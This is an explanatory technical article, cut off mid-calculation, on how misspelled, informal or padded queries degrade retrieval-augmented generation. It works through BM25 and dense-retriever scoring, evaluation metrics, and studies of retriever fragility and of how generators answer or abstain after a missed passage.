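# Retrieval errors as a cause of failure when questions to retrieval-augmented generation are reworded or misspelled

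## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what counts as a perturbed query?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses the retrieved passages to write an answer. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a language model paired with a searchable index of Wikipedia. The method helps most with obscure facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which contains 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to barely known. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right without a search component, and a far smaller model with one did better.

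The text retrieved for the model depends on how the user words the question, and users misspell, ramble and chat. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Style*, published at the computational linguistics conference EACL, measured how far accuracy falls on such queries and concluded that the retrieval component is the primary vulnerability. Whether that conclusion holds depends a good deal on what one measures and where in the system.

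### One question through the pipeline

One of the test questions is "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?", and the answer is Stephen King. For questions like this, Cao and colleagues searched 21,015,324 passages from the English Wikipedia of December 2018, each 100 words long and headed with its article's title. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) had prepared these passages in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. The retriever, the component that ranks passages by their fit to the query, returns the top five. A program pastes these into a prompt along with the question, two solved examples and an instruction to answer briefly, in one sentence and without reasons. The generator, the language model, then writes the answer.

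The informal version of the same question is "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" A person would give both versions the same answer, but they share only three words, "who" and the two words of the title, and most of the new words have nothing to do with books. The retriever uses the reworded question to rank passages, and the generator then reads it alongside the retrieved passages. A wrong answer may therefore mean that none of the five passages named Stephen King, or that one did and the generator still answered incorrectly.

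A sparse retriever matches words. The standard one, BM25, is a scoring rule from the 1990s that needs no training. It uses an index that lists the passages containing each word. A passage scores higher the more of the query's words it contains, with a correction for length. Rare words count for more than common ones, so "Claiborne" matters a great deal here and "the" hardly at all. Word matching gives no credit for synonyms. In an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, a question asks about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, but the passage with the answer calls Sauron the "villain".

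A dense retriever compares learned vectors. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector in advance (a list of 768 numbers in Karpukhin and colleagues' system). When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the retriever returns the passages with the closest vectors. The distances are useful only because of training, which in this system adjusts the encoders on pairs of questions and passages until a question's vector is close to that of the passage that answers it. The retriever can then match "bad guy" with "villain". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the dense retriever found an answer in its top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to the writers reusing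 the passage's words.

### The kinds of perturbation

A query perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a query without changing the correct answer. The Cannes examples below come from *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Cao and colleagues.

| Kind of change | Changed query | Original query |
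|---|---|---|
| Typos | when did the japanese river otter ecome extinct | when did the japanese river otter become extinct |
| Round-trip translation | What company is producing HMS Blankey? | Which company is HMS Blankney produced by? |
| Informal tone | Yo, do you know who wrote Intensity? | Who is the author of Intensity? |
| Politeness | May I kindly inquire which music label represents Time in Place? | What music label is Time in Place represented by? |
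| Low readability | In what location was the establishment of FC Utrecht initiated? | Where was FC Utrecht founded? |
| Redundant text | "I'm curious to know the specific dates", then a long description of the festival and its visitors | when does the cannes film festival take place |
| Added ambiguity | When might the Cannes Film Festival be held? | when does the cannes film festival take place |

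Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the informal, polite and hard-to-read versions. They chose those directions because the standard test questions were already formal, readable and neutral in tone. A program made the typos by altering letters at random, with a 20% chance for each word, and did the round-trip translation through Afrikaans. Perçin and colleagues had GPT-4o write the padded and ambiguous versions and a more formal one. They made typos by replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours in 10% or 25% of a query's words. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, added questions recast as statements and commands, and collected two human rewrites for each of 600 questions.

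A single label can cover more than one change. The Dolores Claiborne rewrite is informal, but it is also nearly twice as long as the original and includes a sentence of padding. Cao and colleagues' informal rewrites were on average 13.65 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the originals. The team found no direct link between added length and lost retrieval quality across the different kinds of change. This makes length a somewhat less likely explanation for the loss under "informal tone", but it does not establish how much of that loss comes from tone.

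### The answer must stay the same

A perturbed query must have the same correct answer as the original. Otherwise, a system could answer the new question correctly and still be marked wrong. Cao and colleagues require that a human annotator would give both versions the same reference answer. To enforce this, they discarded every rewrite that scored 0.7 or lower on an automatic measure of sentence similarity, then had two people check a sample of 250. The original answer still held for 94.67% of the sample.

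Sentence similarity is a loose filter because changing one name leaves the rest of the sentence intact. One solved example in Cao and colleagues' prompts is a question about where Michael Jack was born (Folkestone). The hard-to-read version changes the name to Michael Jackson and the round-trip translation changes it to Michael Jacques, but the answer remains Folkestone in both. In the hand check, more than two altered characters in a name counted as a change of meaning, so HMS "Blankey" passes. The checkers rejected 13.3% of the misspelled queries on Natural Questions. Across nine models, the average loss of answer accuracy on misspelled Natural Questions was 10.07%. One cannot subtract the rejection rate from the accuracy loss, because the sample was small (about 30 queries, if the checkers divided it evenly) and a reader can often recover a name with three wrong letters. But the two figures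 are similar in size, so the smaller effects call for caution.

Ambiguous rewordings are less likely to preserve a question's meaning, because the instruction used to produce them works against it. Perçin and colleagues told GPT-4o to paraphrase each question "while making it unclear to answer". Their example "When might the festival be held?" keeps the original meaning, but another, replacing "rapper" with "artist", can broaden a question to include people the original excluded.

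Rewrites by people can also change what a question means. One question in Jang and colleagues asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier. The human rewrite begins "Who was born first" and so asks for a person, but the reference answer is a film.

### What the scores count

Recall@k measures whether the top k passages include the needed evidence, but studies calculate it differently. Karpukhin and colleagues report the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer, which they call top-k accuracy. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), which introduced the dense retriever Contriever, reports the same measure under the name recall@k. *BEIR* (2021), a collection of retrieval tests, defines recall@k as the fraction of a query's relevant documents that appear in the top k. A retriever that finds one of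 two needed passages scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on BEIR's. Perçin and colleagues take their data from BEIR, so their recall figures presumably follow its definition.

Cao and colleagues describe recall@k differently, as the fraction of retrieved documents that contain the answer. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) defines that as precision. The description must be a slip, because their score for one set of PopQA questions rises from 0.59 at k = 5 to 0.82 at k = 100. If this were precision, an average of 82 of the top 100 passages per question would contain the answer, which is implausible. The scores fit the yes-or-no count, which checks whether any of the top k passages contains the answer and so can only rise with k. However, that count accepts any passage mentioning Stephen King as a hit for the Dolores Claiborne question, including one about his childhood.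 Strictly, a gold passage must contain evidence for the answer.

Three scores are common for the generator's output. Answer match is the share of outputs that contain a correct answer string. Exact match, as *SQuAD* (2016) defines it, requires the whole output to equal a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of output words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are in the output). If the generator writes "Stephen King wrote Dolores Claiborne," answer match is 1 and exact match is 0. Precision is 0.4 because two of the five output words are in the reference, and recall is 1 because both reference words are in the output, so F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

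So exact match penalizes wordy answers, which chatty questions tend to draw. In Cao and colleagues' tests, rewording Natural Questions politely cut exact match by 44.57% but answer match by less than 10%. Answer match is the better measure, though a crude one. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that this kind of matching credits an answer that mentions the right person but rejects him, as in "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". It can also miss correct answers. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) describes a Russian answer that correctly named Brazil and Portugal but failed because the grammar of the sentence had changed the word endings.

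The scoring method can greatly change the measured loss. On informal versions of questions from MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches, one 72-billion-parameter model lost 20.72% when scored by answer match and 4.05% when GPT-5-mini judged the same system's answers. On PopQA, where the answers are mostly names and other short labels, the two methods gave similar losses (10.68% and 11.79%).

Those percentages are relative drops, meaning the loss divided by the original score. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is 10 points in absolute terms and 20% in relative terms. A low starting score makes a relative drop look large. The largest retrieval loss that Cao and colleagues report is 40.41%, for Contriever on informal MS MARCO queries, where recall@5 fell from about 0.25 to 0.15. Contriever lost more in absolute terms on misspelled PopQA questions, where it fell from 0.59 to 0.43, a relative drop of 27.79%.

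### Three test settings

To find out where a loss arises, researchers run the same changed query in different settings. In the closed-book setting, the model gets only the question and must answer from what it learned in training, so any loss comes from how the wording affects the model's understanding and memory. In the oracle setting, the model gets only gold passages, the same ones for the original and the changed query. Retrieval cannot fail there, so any loss must come from how the model reads the question and uses the evidence. The end-to-end setting uses the full system with a real retriever, and a loss can come from either component.

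Perçin and colleagues ran all three and treat the oracle setting as an upper bound. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 scored 0.71 with gold passages and 0.61 with passages from the dense retriever BGE. The queries were unchanged in both cases, so rewording and misspelling did not cause this ten-point gap. Some of the gap may come from distraction, because the oracle setting removes irrelevant passages and also supplies the relevant ones that BGE missed.

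### Weak retrievers and fragile retrievers

A gap on clean queries suggests a weak retriever, one with low recall to begin with. A fragile retriever is one whose recall falls sharply when the wording changes. The retriever with higher recall on clean queries can be the more fragile one, as Perçin and colleagues' recall@5 figures for BioASQ show. On the original queries, BM25 reaches 45.22% and BGE 36.06%. Adding redundant text to the queries lowers BM25 to 25.01%, but BGE only to 33.01%.

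Which retriever counts as more fragile can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. On Natural Questions with typos in 25% of the words, BGE falls from 64.59% to 34.35% and BM25 from 35.87% to 17.12%. BGE loses more points (30 against 19), but BM25 loses a larger share of its score (52% against 47%).

The claim that retrieval is the primary vulnerability of RAG can therefore mean either that retrievers miss too many relevant documents in general, or that they miss many more when the wording changes. Evidence that retrievers miss too many in general does not show that rewording makes them worse. For example, a retriever that misses half the time on both clean and misspelled queries is a serious problem for the system, but it explains none of the accuracy lost to misspelling.

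## Why does a small change of wording make a retriever miss the right passage?

A prompt has room for only a few passages, so the retriever gives the generator only those with the highest scores. A small change of wording can exclude the right passage by lowering its score or by raising the scores of others. Sparse and dense retrievers score passages differently, and they are sensitive to different changes.

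### Misspelled and added words in BM25

BM25 scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each query word t that the passage contains:

contribution of t = IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition counts, and b sets the strength of the length correction. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, set them to 0.9 and 0.4. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words. In a collection of N passages, n of which contain the word, a common version is:

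IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

With these settings, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes exactly its IDF, because the rest of the formula is 1.9 / 1.9, which equals 1. A second occurrence raises the contribution by 31%, and further repetition can bring the total increase to at most 90%.

This example uses the question "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" and the 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages. The passage counts below are invented, and the IDF values are calculated from them.

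| Word | Passages containing it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| claiborne | 2,000 | 9.26 |
| kinda | 3,000 | 8.85 |
| dolores | 8,000 | 7.87 |
| curious | 20,000 | 6.96 |
| hey | 25,000 | 6.73 |
| author | 300,000 | 4.25 |

Suppose the right passage calls *Dolores Claiborne* a novel by Stephen King and never uses the word "author". Leaving out the very common words, which add little, its score is 9.26 + 7.87 = 17.13. A passage about another Dolores, who was an author, scores only 7.87 + 4.25 = 12.12.

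If the user types "Claiborme" and no passage contains that string, the word adds nothing to any passage's score, and the right passage drops to 7.87. It then ties with passages that mention any Dolores and ranks below those that also contain "author". Five of these higher-ranked passages are enough to push it out of the prompt. The harm depends on which word is misspelled. A typo in "author" would have done none, because the right passage does not contain that word.

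Added words raise the scores of other passages but leave the right passage's score unchanged. The informal version of the question still contains both words of the title, so the right passage still scores 17.13. But a passage that quotes song lyrics containing "hey", "kinda" and "curious" now scores 22.54, because the formula gives rare words more weight and slang is rare in an encyclopedia.

### How a typo moves a query vector

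The encoder in a dense retriever reads text as subword tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "become" usually has its own token. The misspelling "ecome" in "when did the japanese river otter ecome extinct" probably doesn't, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, perhaps "eco" and "me", that have little to do with the meaning of "become".

The encoder gives each token a vector that depends on the tokens around it, then pools these into a single vector for the query. Encoders of the type used in BERT, a 2018 language model that many retrievers build on, average the token vectors or take the vector of a marker at the start. Retrievers built on large language models usually take the vector of the last token. In either case, one odd word can shift the whole query vector. The correctly spelled words still shape it, so the amount of damage varies,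 whereas BM25 loses the misspelled word's contribution entirely.

The retriever computes the passage vectors in advance, so a change to the question moves only the query vector. Call the query vector q, the right passage r and a wrong passage w. If the score is the dot product, the right passage leads by q · (r − w). A typo that shifts the query vector by δ changes the lead to q · (r − w) + δ · (r − w). The wrong passage then ranks higher if the second term is negative and larger in size than the first. Even a small shift can cause this if the lead was small and the shift points against r − w. A shift at right angles to r − w leaves the lead unchanged, however large the shift is. Among 21 million passages, small leads are presumably common.

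This suggests that a retriever should be more fragile if its passage vectors crowd together. Li and colleagues measured crowding in seven dense retrievers as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of passages. More crowded retrievers did lose more accuracy when queries contained misspellings, with a correlation of 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on MS MARCO. Because seven retrievers is a small sample, the team also trained a small retriever with a penalty that spread its vectors out. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and accuracy on clean queries did not change, but the retriever did not become consistently more robust. Perhaps spreading the vectors out widens the gaps between passages but also increases how far a change of wording moves the query. Crowding may still help predict which retrievers are fragile.

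### Which changes hurt which retrievers

Perçin and colleagues tested the retrievers without a generator and concluded that dense retrievers handle redundant text better, while sparse retrievers handle typos better. The table shows the share of recall@5 that each retriever lost, calculated from the scores in their paper. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require evidence from more than one Wikipedia passage.

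| Questions | Change | BM25 | BGE (dense) | Contriever (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Redundant text | 26% | 7% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | Redundant text | 34% | 15% | 11% |
| BioASQ | Redundant text | 45% | 8% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | Typos in 25% of words | 31% | 34% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | Typos in 25% of words | 52% | 47% | 47% |
| BioASQ | Typos in 25% of words | 34% | 23% | 28% |

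The conclusion about redundant text holds on all three sets by a wide margin. It also fits the formula, since every added word can raise the score of a wrong passage. A variant of BM25 that scores the document's title as a separate field lost less than plain BM25 on every set (36% against 45% on BioASQ, for example), perhaps because padding words match titles less often than body text.

The evidence on typos is weaker and does not support a general rule that word matching withstands them better. BM25 holds up slightly better on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions it does better only when the loss is measured in points. On BioASQ it loses more by either measure, dropping 15 points, against 8 for BGE and 10 for Contriever. This may be because biomedical questions often depend on one or two technical terms, and BM25 cannot match a misspelled term.

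Rewriting queries in a more formal tone did the least harm overall, but it also hurt word matching. On HotpotQA, BM25 scored 54.20% on the formal rewrites and 54.34% on queries with typos in 10% of their words. BM25 cannot match a formal synonym that the passage does not use, just as it cannot match a misspelled word.

### How far the right passage falls

A passage that drops out of the top five may still rank not far below it. Cao and colleagues counted how often the answer appeared in the top 5, 10, 20 and 100 passages. Averaged over their four question sets, typos cut Contriever's recall by 22.2% at k = 5 but by only 12.0% at k = 100. For ModernBERT Embed, a newer dense retriever, the scores in their tables give losses of 14.8% at k = 5 and 6.2% at k = 100. (Their text gives 20.1% and 9.8%, but those are the figures for round-trip translation.) They conclude that the relevant documents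 move down the list rather than disappear from it.

That is partly right. Recall on clean queries rises with k, so a constant loss in points becomes a smaller percentage. In points, Contriever's average loss shrinks much less, from 12.8 at k = 5 to 9.5 at k = 100, and the four question sets differ:

| Questions | Points lost at k = 5 | Points lost at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.3 | 10.9 |
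| EntityQuestions | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| MS MARCO | 5.3 | 6.6 |

Looking further down the list recovers over 40% of the loss on Natural Questions and EntityQuestions (simple questions built from facts in the Wikidata database), but very little on PopQA. Many PopQA questions consist of a name and a relation, so a typo in an obscure name leaves the retriever with almost no useful information. On MS MARCO, the loss grows slightly. A typo therefore removes the answer from the top 100 passages for about one question in ten. The true figure may be higher, because a list of 100 passages contains more accidental mentions of the answer than a list of five.

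The drop in rank still matters in practice, because a prompt that holds only five passages leaves out an answer at rank 8 just as it leaves out one at rank 8,000. A later component that reorders the list could recover only the answer at rank 8.

### Are newer and larger retrievers less fragile?

By 2022, Zhuang and Zuccon had shown that misspellings make dense retrievers built on BERT less accurate, and had proposed a character-based encoder and a training method to reduce the effect. Most of the retrievers in the tests above are from that generation or slightly newer, whereas many current ones are built on large language models with billions of parameters.

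Li and colleagues compared the two kinds. They tested eight dense retrievers on Natural Questions, MS MARCO, HotpotQA and FiQA, and repeated every test with five random seeds. Two have BERT-style encoders: Contriever (110 million parameters, in a version trained on MS MARCO) and BGE-M3 (561 million). Three are general-purpose retrievers built on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3, Linq and GTE. The other three, ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, are also built on language models but were trained for queries that require reasoning. Li and colleagues did not include BM25 in these tests, so the results don't show how word matching compares.

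Their score is nDCG@10, which depends on where in the top ten the relevant passages appear. If a query has one relevant passage, the score is 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.39 at rank 5. Beyond rank 10, the score is zero. If the passage falls from rank 1 to rank 5, nDCG@10 drops by 61% but recall@5 doesn't change. The drop rates below are therefore not comparable with the recall losses above.

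| Change | Method | Drop in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | One letter-level error in one keyword | MS MARCO: Contriever about 42%, BGE-M3 about 17%, Qwen3, Linq and GTE 6–12%, DIVER and ReasonEmbed about 27% |
| Synonym | A synonym in place of one word | MS MARCO: 22–27% |
| Paraphrase | Round-trip translation or a paraphrasing model | MS MARCO: 13–20%; HotpotQA: about 3% |
| Reordering | Two words trade places | Natural Questions: Contriever about 3%, several of the larger retrievers more |
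| Keyword style | Removal of words such as "the" and "in" | MS MARCO: 3–10%; Natural Questions: BGE-M3 about 20.5% |

The general-purpose retrievers built on language models are much less affected by misspellings, at least on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, Contriever again did worst, at about 24%, but the others were closer together. One explanation is that language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which is full of typos. Li and colleagues consider their results consistent with this but not proof of it.

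Replacing words with synonyms hurt every retriever on MS MARCO, and the newer models had much less of an advantage here. Some of this loss may come from the method, because automatic synonym replacement can garble a question. For example, it turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". Query length probably matters too. MS MARCO queries average six words and HotpotQA queries nearly eighteen, so changing one word alters a much larger part of an MS MARCO query. That would also help explain why paraphrasing does so little harm on HotpotQA.

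Within one family of models, larger retrievers handle rewording and misspelling better. Qwen3's retriever comes in three sizes, and on Natural Questions the drop from misspellings shrank from 17.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1% with 8 billion. The gains from size were smaller and less regular for reordering and paraphrasing.

But a large, recent model can still handle misspellings poorly. ReasonEmbed, released in October 2025, builds on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, yet it lost about 27% with misspellings on MS MARCO, while the general-purpose Qwen3 retriever of the same size lost no more than 12%. Since the two share a family and a size, the difference most likely comes from how their developers trained them for retrieval. GTE was the steadiest of the eight retrievers across all the changes, but its developers have not published the details of its training, so outsiders cannot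 say why.

The two retrievers that Cao and colleagues tested fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. ModernBERT lost less than Contriever to typos (14.8% against 22.2%) but slightly more to round-trip translation (20.1% against 19.0%). The team suggests that ModernBERT's robustness comes from more varied training data and from training to fill in masked words. The second reason seems unlikely to explain the difference, since BERT, on which Contriever builds, was also trained that way.

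Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decoding?*, also found that misspellings hurt older retrievers more than newer ones. On MS MARCO, misspellings lowered the score of TAS-B, an older BERT-based retriever, by about 44%, and the scores of three recent dense retrievers by 18–26%. One of the three was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever, which lost at most 12% on the same benchmark in Li and colleagues' test. The two tests used different measures (Mekonnen and colleagues used the reciprocal of the first relevant passage's rank, which drops more sharply when that passage slips from the top), and the typos may differ too. The finding that newer retrievers lose less is more reliable than any single percentage.

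Newer general-purpose retrievers are therefore less fragile, mainly when the change is a typo. This limits what we can conclude from the studies of complete RAG systems, in which Cao and colleagues used Contriever and ModernBERT, and Perçin and colleagues used BGE, Contriever and BM25. Misspellings would probably reduce performance less in a system with a stronger recent retriever, but rephrasing could still reduce it a good deal.

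### Retrievers that generate an identifier

A generative retriever is a language model that reads the query and writes the identifier of a passage, one symbol at a time, instead of comparing the query with stored vectors. Mekonnen and colleagues tested one called PAG, in which each passage has an identifier of eight symbols. At each step, PAG keeps the 100 most promising beginnings of identifiers and discards the rest. If it discards the beginning of the right identifier, it cannot return to it later.

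PAG is meant to prevent this by planning before it generates any identifiers. It gives weights to tokens that suit the query, then adds up the weights of each passage's 64 planning tokens. The 1,000 passages with the highest totals get a bonus, which makes the beginnings of their identifiers less likely to be discarded.

Misspellings disrupt PAG's plan. On TREC-DL 2019, a set of 43 MS MARCO queries with detailed relevance judgments, they lowered nDCG@10 from 0.669 to 0.452. Synonyms lowered it to 0.526 and paraphrases to 0.596, but swapping two words lowered it only to 0.654. On average, just 37 of the plan's top 100 passages stayed the same after a misspelling, compared with 80 after a swap. Mekonnen and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that subword tokens are partly responsible, because a small edit can split a word into rare pieces that no longer trigger the right planning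 tokens. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because another table in their paper gives PAG's clean score on these queries as 0.703, and the paper does not explain the difference. On the much larger MS MARCO development set, with 6,980 queries, the score also fell, from 0.410 to 0.245.

To measure how much of the loss came from the bad plan, the team gave PAG the misspelled query with the plan for the correctly spelled one. On TREC-DL 2019 this restored 0.058 of the 0.217 lost, about a quarter. Most of the loss therefore arose elsewhere, presumably because the step that generates the identifier also uses the misspelled query.

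### Long queries and unrelated text

All these tests used fairly short queries, in which one misspelled word can be a large part of the query. *RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used much longer ones. Its system, also called RAFT, searches closed customer-support cases for ones that resemble an open case. The query is the open case's message history so far, and the synthetic cases in the benchmark average 2,767 tokens over about ten messages. A search counts as a hit if it finds at least one case with the same cause and solution.

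The team added noise to the queries when 30% or 60% of a case's messages were available, and gave RAFT and an ordinary RAG system the same noisy text. The table shows the change in hit rate, in percentage points.

| Noise | Messages available | Ordinary RAG | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light typos | 30% | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Light typos | 60% | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| Removal of 40% of updates | 30% | −1.05 | −0.39 |
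| Removal of 40% of updates | 60% | −1.27 | −0.83 |
| One unrelated message | 30% | −25.93 | −11.14 |
| One unrelated message | 60% | −49.31 | −9.36 |

The typos had almost no effect, but there were very few of them. Zhang and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters in 2% of the words with five or more letters. Even in a query of more than a thousand words, that comes to perhaps ten errors, and an important term is likely to appear again with the correct spelling. Removing two fifths of the updates also had very little effect, which suggests that these queries repeat most of what the retriever needs. A question such as "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" does not repeat its key terms.

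Adding one unrelated message was far more harmful. With 60% of the messages available, ordinary RAG normally finds a matching case about 77% of the time, so a loss of 49 points makes it fail on most queries. Perçin and colleagues found that dense retrievers tolerate redundant text, but the text they added was on the same subject as the question. For example, they added a description of the Cannes festival to a question about the festival. The message that Zhang and colleagues inserted came from a different category of technical problem. Added text on the same subject leaves the query vector in roughly the right region, while text on another subject pulls it towards other passages.

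That does not explain everything in the table. The unrelated message makes up a smaller share of the longer query, yet it did almost twice as much damage there, and Zhang and colleagues do not say why. They also did not isolate the reason RAFT loses less than ordinary RAG. RAFT searches short summaries of each stage of a case, while ordinary RAG searches pieces of the raw messages. RAFT also combines vector similarity with BM25. Either difference could account for its smaller loss.

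## How does a missed passage become a wrong answer?

Suppose a typo makes the retriever miss the passage about *Dolores Claiborne*. The generator still receives five passages, perhaps about other people called Dolores, and it still has whatever it learned in training. It may answer "Stephen King" from memory, give a wrong name from memory or from one of the passages, or decline to answer. The usual scores count only the first outcome as correct and treat a refusal the same as a wrong answer, although most users would prefer the refusal.

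How often each outcome occurs depends on the model, the question, the prompt and the passages that take the place of the right one.

### Correct answers without the evidence

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used a language model to assess whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer each question. When it did not, the leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. The team thinks most of these answers came from what the models had learned in training. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined a partly useful passage with learned information. For example, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages name the actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model has to supply the role from its training.

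A prompt can prevent nearly all such answers. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) to answer only from the passages and to abstain if these were insufficient. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the models attempted at most 1% of the questions. However, a model that abstains also loses any correct answer it could have given from memory.

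### Near misses

A retriever returns the closest passages it can find, and these can look relevant without containing the answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born and a passage that gives his son's birth date. They told models to output "NO-RESPONSE" if a passage lacked the answer, and measured how likely the models were to answer anyway. Models were more likely to answer when the irrelevant passage came from near the top of the list than from further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the list by relevance, made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for over 60% of queries.

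In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied pages that give an answer only in general terms. They asked which disease a drug treats, or which disease rules out its use, and offered five diseases and "Not enough information to tell" as options. The table shows the results for their three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | What the page names | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
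| Qwen2.5 7B | The exact disease | 71.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Only its broader family | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Neither | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | The exact disease | 77.4% | 15.1% | 7.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Only its broader family | 37.2% | 44.7% | 18.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Neither | 30.6% | 24.4% | 45.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | The exact disease | 72.6% | 7.5% | 19.8% |
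| Granite 3.1 8B | Only its broader family | 30.2% | 26.5% | 43.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Neither | 15.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% |

When a page named only the disease's family, the models declined to answer much less often than when it named neither the disease nor the family, and about half of the answers they gave were wrong. Because the rows cover different questions, the team also edited the pages for one set of 130 questions. The models declined 17.4 percentage points less often when the team replaced the disease's name with its family name than when it deleted the sentence.

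A page that is close to the right one can also lead a model to miss a question it would answer correctly from memory. OLMo 2 correctly answered a question about the drug lovastatin without a page, but chose a related disease after reading a page that mentioned only "hyperlipidemia". The multiple-choice format probably encourages such guesses. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the disease family, and 17.5–45.0% of the answers repeated the family name. Answer match would count these answers as wrong, although they are vague rather than false.

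The worst case is a passage that states a wrong answer. Setiawan created such passages by swapping names, such as replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. Even with the instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions. Across the five abstention methods tested, 59.6% of the answers repeated the false name, 36.2% gave some other wrong answer and only 4.3% were correct. A misspelled query does not put errors into the collection, so these figures do not estimate what happens after an ordinary miss. The models could also answer only 12% of the questions from memory, so they had little stored knowledge to contradict the passages.

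### When models decline

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tried to prevent models from answering correctly from memory. They wrote 300 questions about features of the game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after March 2025, and let models search an older copy of the wiki. They tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for 40 configurations in all. The models correctly said that they lacked the information on 17.1% of the questions without a search, and on 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

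One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives (the answer is 4). Gemma 4 31B declined to answer, responding that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Qwen3 32B received passages from the same search but answered that the item did not exist and would give 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without a search, gave a made-up answer of 8. Thakur and colleagues count Qwen3's response as a failure too, because an old wiki cannot show that something doesn't exist now.

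The Minecraft figures cover only questions that neither source could answer, so they are better evidence of what happens after a miss than the figures from Joren and colleagues, which seem to show the opposite, that models decline less when they have passages. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Those figures include questions for which the passages contained the answer, which a model should decline less often.

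The Minecraft test also included something close to padded queries, since each question follows a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. When the team removed the scenarios, all ten models correctly declined to answer more often. With the scenarios included, the search tends to return passages about familiar parts of the game that lack the needed fact. But the team removed the scenarios from both the search query and the prompt, so the improvement may come from either change.

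Models can also decline too often. Trust-Align 3B, which its developers fine-tuned to abstain, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it builds on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise found that some models, especially smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, often decline even when the passages are enough to answer the question.

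### How lost recall becomes lost accuracy

A short formula connects these outcomes to overall accuracy. Let r be the chance that the retriever finds the evidence, u the generator's accuracy when it does, and m the generator's accuracy when it does not. Overall accuracy is:

A = r × u + (1 − r) × m

Let r′, u′ and m′ be the values after a change of wording. The loss of accuracy is then:

A − A′ = (r − r′)(u − m) + r′(u − u′) + (1 − r′)(m − m′)

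This follows from changing one value at a time. Lowering r to r′ moves a share r − r′ of the questions from accuracy u to accuracy m, which lowers overall accuracy by (r − r′)(u − m). Lowering u to u′ then affects only the share r′ of questions that still have their evidence, and lowering m to m′ affects only the remaining 1 − r′.

Suppose r, u and m start at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.20 and fall to 0.48, 0.77 and 0.17. Accuracy falls from 56.0% to 45.8%, a loss of 10.2 points:

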